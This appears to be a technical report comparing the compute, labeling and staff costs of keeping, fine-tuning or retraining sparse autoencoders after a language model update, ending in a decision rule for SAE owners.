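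*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested the cheapest option, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Detection on 100 passages costs $58 per 100,000 latents, about a tenth of the estimate for Llama. At that rate, 30 million latents would cost $17,400. On 50 GPT-2 latents, Jev reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 with the real descriptions and 0.50 with shuffled ones, so it was using the descriptions. Jev can't write descriptions, so the owner still needs another model to do that.

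An owner can also label fewer latents. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* first estimates which latents affect the model's output on a task, then describes only those. At the paper's price, labeling 1,000 latents would cost $23.50. Selecting too few latents can leave out important ones. The method kept a latent that fires on the "and" between two names when the limit was 100 latents per prompt, but dropped it when the limit was 50.

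### How reliable the descriptions are

Automated descriptions are usually informative but often incomplete. In tests on Gemma 2 9B by Paulo and colleagues, the median description scored 0.74 on detection, against 0.51 for random descriptions, and a quarter scored below 0.63. Descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those from Llama, and both scored about the same as descriptions written by a person. A more expensive model may therefore not help much.

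The team also had people rate how well 81 descriptions matched the text. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, where 1 would mean the same order. The scores are good enough to separate clearly good descriptions from clearly bad ones, but not to rank descriptions of similar quality.

Some latents score badly because the test measures how well an explanation predicts when they fire, not how well it describes their effect on the output. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but no simple pattern in the preceding text predicts when it fires, and its detection score was 0.6. A description of its effect on the output would be more useful. Testing that description would require activating the latent artificially and examining what the model writes.

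A high score can also be misleading. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia and found that most positive examples had the latent's strongest token in the center. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the center token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that did the scoring averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia hadn't saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. The language models probably weren't using this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Still, a fuzzing score from such a test is weak evidence that the description is right.

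Detection avoids this problem because its passages have no marks. It was also the most stable of the four methods that van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, but it was still unstable. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents, and a share below 0.5 counts as poor. When they changed only which activating examples the pipeline drew, the share for detection was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model.

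Detection was much more stable when only the description's wording changed, with shares of 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing's shares on the same test were 0.24 and 0.27, so its results depended heavily on wording. This is a reason not to use fuzzing alone, even though it agreed best with the human ratings in the earlier study.

An owner who sampled more text might see less instability than Van der Ben and colleagues did. They drew their examples from 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, about a thirtieth of the text in EleutherAI's pipeline. Average scores were also much steadier than individual ones. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text. The tests are therefore better for detecting whether a dictionary's descriptions have deteriorated overall than for identifying which ones have.

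### Why retraining means labeling again

Few of the old descriptions can be reused for a new SAE trained from scratch, even if the model hasn't changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

They paired the latents of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions, maximizing the total cosine similarity each time. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

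| Model | Latents | Shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions, though on average they were harder to describe than the shared ones. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its closest match in the other SAE fired on fragments of words. Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

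These figures are for TopK SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The overlap was larger for ReLU SAEs, and earlier studies found that small SAEs for GPT-2 shared more than 90 percent of their latents. The overlap increased with training time and decreased with dictionary size.

An owner could match the old and new SAEs and copy the descriptions of the latents they share. For a dictionary like the one for Llama 3 8B, the owner would still have to write about 70 percent of the descriptions. After a model update, that share would probably be higher, since the activations would change as well as the seed. The copied descriptions would also need checking, so the saving would be small.

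The owner might get more overlap by starting the new SAE from the same random weights as the old one. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, and suspect this is why another team could match latents so well between neighboring layers. They didn't test whether it helps across a model update.

Shorter training runs don't avoid relabeling either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference in preserving the model's predictions.

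If a short run from scratch also gives acceptable reconstructions, the warm start in the Mistral-7B experiment saved less training than the token counts suggest, and the main advantage of warm starts may be that they preserve descriptions. The evidence that a short run is enough is limited. Ghosh and colleagues measured predictions by loss recovered, which makes most SAEs look good. They also sampled their 5 million activations at random from a much longer stream of text, so the data was probably more varied than 5 million consecutive tokens.

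A later study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. If that holds generally, an owner who retrains could label the most influential latents first and leave many of the others unlabeled.

### Selective relabeling after a warm start

Each latent in a warm-started SAE keeps its index, so each old description can be tested on the latent with the same index. The owner could run the updated model and SAE over a fresh sample of text, score the old descriptions on the new activations, and rewrite only those that fail. There seems to be no published test of this procedure after a model update.

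*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a similar check to select latents with good descriptions, rather than to find descriptions that have become outdated. It gives a language model an existing description and a set of passages that activate the latent, and asks for a yes or no on each passage.

Whether selective relabeling saves money depends on the relative prices of writing and scoring. Let w be the price of writing a description, s the price of scoring one, and p the share of old descriptions that fail. The price per latent is then

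full relabeling = w + s

selective relabeling = s + p × (w + s)

Selective relabeling is cheaper only if p is less than w/(w + s). The next table gives prices per million latents, assuming that 20 percent of the old descriptions fail.

| Models and test | Writing | Scoring | Full relabeling | Selective relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five passages | $3,400 | $2,540 | $5,940 | $3,730 |
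| Llama 70B, detection on 100 passages | $200 | $5,880 | $6,080 | $7,100 |

With five passages, selective relabeling costs less than full relabeling if fewer than 57 percent of the descriptions fail. With 100 passages, it saves money only if fewer than about 3 percent fail, because the owner pays for the expensive test on every latent and again for each rewritten description. Rewriting every description without scoring any would cost $200.

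Testing each description on five passages is affordable but too crude to decide which descriptions are outdated. A scoring model that guessed because a description was useless would still get at least four of the five right 19 percent of the time, so many outdated descriptions would pass. A cheap scorer such as Jev could help by lowering the price of testing 100 passages per latent to $580 per million latents. The owner could also test only the latents that fire in different places after the update.

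Testing a random sample first could also save money. Scoring 1,000 old descriptions on the new model, with 100 passages each, would cost about $6 with Llama and estimate the failure rate to within about 3 percentage points. Individual scores are unstable, so some descriptions would fail even if nothing had changed. Scoring the same 1,000 on the old model, with fresh passages, would show how many. If the two failure rates were about the same, there would be little reason to relabel the whole dictionary.

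Ordinary detection would still miss some changes in meaning. For example, the SAE-Track latent for the word "firm" narrowed to text about companies. The old description would fit every passage that activates the narrowed latent, and it would correctly rule out nearly all the negative examples, because randomly chosen passages rarely contain the word. It would therefore get a high score despite being too broad.

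Better negative examples could fix this. An owner who saved the old activations could use passages that activated the latent before the update but no longer do. For the latent above, these would include phrases such as "a firm threat", which a scorer using the old description would wrongly predict activate the latent.

Keeping old descriptions has benefits besides saving money. People may have corrected some by hand, or built monitoring rules around particular latents, and a new description might be worded differently even if the latent hadn't changed. A person can read the new examples for those latents directly, which is practical for a few hundred latents but not for a whole dictionary.

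## The cost of one model update by each route

Published labeling prices are in dollars per latent, while SAE training compute is measured in FLOPs. Comparing the two requires a price per GPU-hour and a realistic estimate of how many FLOPs a GPU performs in an hour.

### The price of a FLOP

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, an index of completed Nvidia H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53. Long contracts can cost less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year contracts at $2.35 in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. Guaranteed short-term capacity costs more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's price as $5.97. The estimates below use $3 per hour.

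For utilization, the best published figure comes from Lieberum and colleagues, who reached 50.8 percent of their chips' theoretical speed when training an SAE with 131,072 latents. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and half as many in TF32, the format its fast matrix units use for 32-bit data. Half of the TF32 speed is 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which gives

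one H100 hour = 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

10¹⁸ FLOPs = $3.33

This is half the speed assumed in the earlier H100 estimates, which were for 16-bit training.

Storing activations can cost more than regenerating them. At $20 per terabyte per month, roughly the list price of standard cloud storage, keeping the 13 terabytes of Mistral-7B activations for a month would cost $262, while collecting them again would cost $17. The fine-tuning run's 82 gigabytes would cost under $2 a month to keep. Lieberum and colleagues found storage much cheaper than regeneration, but they noted that the result depends on the infrastructure, and Google presumably pays far less for its own disks than a customer pays for cloud storage. The estimates below therefore assume that the owner generates activations during training and stores only a small buffer.

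### Two sizes of update

| | One Mistral-7B SAE | Suite the size of Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 1 | 431 configurations, about five sparsity levels each |
| Latents to label | 131,072 | 33.9 million |
| Retraining | 800 million tokens, 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 4 to 16 billion tokens, 7.9 × 10²² FLOPs |
| Fine-tuning | 5 million tokens, 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 1/160 of those tokens, 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs (extrapolated) |

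The suite's retraining figure is the midpoint of Gemma Scope's published compute plus 1.4 × 10²² FLOPs for extra passes through the language models, since the owner isn't storing activations. The number of latents is based on the owner labeling only one sparsity level per configuration. Labeling all five would cost five times as much.

No one has published what it takes to fine-tune a suite this large. Extrapolating from the ratio in the Mistral-7B experiment gives 50 million tokens for most of the SAEs. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and some layers may need more than others.

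The labeling estimates use the Llama 70B prices from Paulo and colleagues, which are $200 per million latents for writing descriptions and $5,880 per million for testing each description on 100 passages. The total is about 0.6 cents per latent.

Scoring every old description costs almost as much as replacing them all, so the selective route needs a cheaper filter. The owner runs the old model with the old SAE and the new model with the fine-tuned SAE over the same 10 million tokens, then relabels only the latents that fire on clearly different tokens in the two runs. This comparison costs about 50 cents for the single SAE. The estimates use a placeholder of 20 percent for the share of latents relabeled, because no one has measured this share after an update.

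Every route except retraining also includes checking the old descriptions. For the single SAE, the owner tests 1,000 of them on both the old and new models, which costs $12. For the suite, the checks cost about $800. They cover 100 descriptions per configuration and a reconstruction test of every SAE on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the same amount of text that Lieberum and colleagues used.

### What each route costs

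| Route | Mistral-7B: compute | Mistral-7B: labels and checks | Mistral-7B: total | Suite: compute | Suite: labels and checks | Suite: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | $0 | $12 | $12 | $0 | $800 | $800 |
| Fine-tune | $0.21 | $12 | $12 | $1,650* | $800 | $2,450* |
| Fine-tune, relabel 20% | $1 | $171 | $172 | $1,650* | $42,000 | $43,700* |
| Retrain, relabel all | $34 | $797 | $831 | $263,000 | $206,000 | $469,000 |

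*Extrapolated.

For the single SAE, training from scratch costs $34 and labeling costs $797, so the 160-fold reduction in training tokens saves less than 5 percent of the total. Most of the saving comes from keeping the old descriptions. At these prices, the compute for training from scratch would match the cost of labeling only at about 19 billion tokens.

For the suite, training and labeling cost similar amounts when the owner starts over. The suite uses more compute per labeled latent because most of its SAEs train on 8 billion tokens, and the owner trains SAEs at five sparsity levels but labels only one level. After a warm start, labeling is the largest cost if the owner relabels more than 0.8 percent of the latents. If fine-tuning needs ten times as many tokens as assumed, that threshold rises to 8 percent.

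The comparison also holds when measured in compute instead of dollars. Writing and testing one description takes about 18,000 tokens, or 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs with a 70-billion-parameter model. Labeling the suite would then take 8.7 × 10²² FLOPs, more than retraining it. Most of those tokens are instructions repeated for every batch of passages. A labeling system that processed the instructions only once could reduce the total to about 3.0 × 10²² FLOPs, still about 60 times the estimated compute for fine-tuning the suite.

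The routes don't produce SAEs of the same quality. In the Mistral-7B experiment, fine-tuning on 5 million tokens closed only half the cross-entropy gap between the unchanged SAE and a new one. But fine-tuning on 50 million tokens would cost only about $2, and on 100 million about $4, so there is little reason to stop at 5 million.

### Changing the labeling model

The price of labeling depends heavily on the models and on how thoroughly the owner tests each description. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used EleutherAI's pipeline to interpret 540 latents for about $50, with $5 spent on writing descriptions and $45 on scoring them. That is about 9 cents per latent, about fifteen times the Llama estimate.

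| Labeling method | Price per latent | One Mistral-7B SAE | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, writing only | $0.0002 | $26 | $6,800 |
| Llama, with tests on 100 passages | $0.0061 | $797 | $206,000 |
| GPT-5.2 for writing, GPT-5 mini for testing | $0.0235 | $3,080 | $797,000 |
| Language-specific study | $0.093 | $12,100 | $3.1 million |

If the owner skips the tests, labeling is no longer clearly the largest cost. Writing all the descriptions for the single SAE would cost $26, less than retraining it. For the suite, writing new descriptions for 20 percent of the latents would cost about $1,400, slightly less than the estimated cost of fine-tuning. But the descriptions would be unverified, so skipping the tests is a poor way to save money if people will rely on them to monitor a model.

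An open model may offer a better compromise. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that, among models of similar measured intelligence, the cheapest open one completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed one. If that held for labeling, the $0.0235 price would fall to about half a cent. But the ratio could differ because labeling consists mostly of reading long prompts.

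GPU prices matter mainly for retraining the suite, which takes about 88,000 H100 hours. The compute would cost $206,000 at the March contract price of $2.35 an hour, the same as labeling, and $524,000 at Amazon's $5.97. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an average price of $6.62 for the second half of 2023, so a budget can quickly go out of date.

Price changes may continue to alter the cost of labeling relative to training. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and GPU rental prices moved in opposite directions during the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rental prices had risen 35 percent since January. This suggests that token prices fell, which would make labeling cheaper relative to training.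 For the single SAE, though, labeling would have to become more than 20 times cheaper to cost less than retraining.

### More latents to relabel, or more updates

The cost of selective relabeling is nearly proportional to the share of latents the filter flags. For the suite, the total would be about $13,000 if the filter flagged 5 percent of latents and $106,000 if it flagged 50 percent.

The share of outdated descriptions could be large even after a small update, since Chopra measured much larger changes in latents than in raw activations. The owner would have to measure that share, though, because it can't be read from his similarity scores.

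The next table gives annual costs for the suite, assuming that every update is alike.

| Route | 1 update | 4 updates | 12 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | $2,450 | $9,800 | $29,400 |
| Fine-tune, relabel 20% | $43,700 | $175,000 | $524,000 |
| Retrain, relabel all | $469,000 | $1.9 million | $5.6 million |

With monthly updates, selective relabeling costs slightly more in a year than retraining and relabeling everything once. The owner could save money by fine-tuning every month but relabeling only at the end of the year. If each update changed an independent 20 percent of latents, 93 percent would have changed at least once after twelve updates. Relabeling them all once would cost about $192,000, compared with $495,000 for relabeling after every update. In the meantime, though, more and more descriptions would be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to relabel the few hundred latents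 that people actually use after every update and leave the rest until later.

For the single SAE, twelve updates with selective relabeling cost about $2,100, and twelve full replacements cost about $10,000. Either total might be less than the cost of the staff who do the work.

### Costs that FLOP counts miss

#### Staff time and failed runs

At $100 an hour, a day of an engineer's time costs $800, about as much as retraining and fully relabeling the Mistral-7B SAE. Anyone with only one SAE is therefore better off with the route that needs the least human work. That work includes setting up fine-tuning, which can go wrong in ways that training from scratch doesn't.

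Anyone fine-tuning the public Gemma Scope SAEs with the original sparsity setting would first have to restore the activation scaling used in training. Lieberum and colleagues scaled activations to a standard size so that one set of hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) would work across layers. After training, they built the scaling into the weights so that users could run the SAEs on raw activations. If the scaling weren't restored before fine-tuning, the sparsity penalty would have the wrong strength relative to the reconstruction error.

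Trial runs cost little for one SAE. Ten fine-tuning runs would cost about $2, and ten training runs from scratch would cost $340. Repeating a tenth of the suite's retraining would add $26,000. The published compute may already include some test runs, so adding a large allowance for hyperparameter sweeps could count those runs twice.

#### Tools that depend on latent numbers

Retraining breaks any monitoring rule that refers to a latent by its number, so someone has to find a replacement latent or rebuild the rule. Paulo and Belrose found a 30 percent overlap for Llama 3 8B. At that rate, about seven in ten latents used in such rules might have no counterpart in the new autoencoder.

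Suppose a company has 200 rules and each takes an hour to rebuild and test. At $100 an hour, the work would cost $20,000, more than twenty times as much as retraining and relabeling the single SAE. A warm start keeps the feature numbers, but the company would still need to test the rules. If a fifth of them needed an hour's repair, the repairs would cost $4,000, plus the cost of the tests.

#### New concepts

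A warm-started SAE might miss something the model learned during the update. The risk is small if fine-tuning mostly reuses existing concepts, as Galichin and colleagues argue. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that earlier crosscoder studies found concepts with no direction in the base model. Their paper examines how sparsity training can distort such comparisons, so some of those concepts may not have been new.

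Training one new SAE from scratch, without labeling it, is a cheap way to check the fine-tuned SAE. If the new SAE explains much more of the variance at the same L0, the fine-tuned one is probably missing something. For Mistral-7B, this costs $34. For Gemma 2 9B, training new residual-stream SAEs at three layers, each with 131,072 latents and 8 billion training tokens, would cost about $800. The comparison could still miss a rare but important concept, such as a hidden trigger, because a rare concept would hardly affect the average variance explained.

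### A decision rule

If the new model comes from a fresh pretraining run, the owner should plan to train a new SAE. Translating the old SAE first, as Chen and colleagues did, would save at most about half of the $34, which is not worth the extra work. It might be worth trying for a suite of SAEs, where half the compute would cost about $130,000.

If the new model inherits the old one's weights, the owner should test the unchanged SAE before training anything. Kissane and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens to test transfer, and running Mistral-7B on 100,000 tokens with and without the SAE costs about a cent. The owner should run this test on the kind of text the SAE was trained on and on text from the new model's intended use, then compare the results with the old model's on the same texts. For conversations, the owner should measure cross-entropy only on the model's responses, because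 Kissane and colleagues found it hard to interpret on user prompts, which chat training doesn't teach the model to predict.

The thresholds below are judgments based on the few published cases. They exclude activations of unusual length, which the owner should count and test separately.

| Result on the new model, compared with the old | Action |
|---|---|
| Explained variance falls by less than 10 points, and the cross-entropy increase grows by less than 0.05 | Keep the SAE |
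| Either measure is worse than that, but explained variance stays above zero | Fine-tune and test again |
| Explained variance falls below zero | Try fine-tuning on one layer, and retrain if it fails |

By this rule, the owner of the Mistral-7B SAE could have kept it for the chat model if the outliers didn't matter. Its explained variance fell by 7 points, and the cross-entropy increase became slightly smaller. The Qwen1.5 SAE lost 15 points of explained variance and would need fine-tuning. Gemma v1 2B falls in the last row, where a fine-tune is worth trying because it takes so little compute.

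An SAE that passes these tests can still have outdated descriptions, so the owner also needs the $12 check of 1,000 descriptions on both models. If the failure rate rises by less than about 4 percentage points, chance could explain the difference, and only the latents used in important tools need individual checks. If it rises by more, the owner should compare where the latents fire and relabel the ones that changed.

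If most descriptions fail, fine-tuning loses its main advantage for a single SAE. The owner has to pay for labeling either way, and training a new SAE would add only $34 to that bill and might produce a better one. For a suite, however, fine-tuning could save about $260,000 in compute even if every latent needed a new description. Before relying on that saving, the owner should fine-tune SAEs at a few layers, including the last, and compare them with SAEs trained from scratch.
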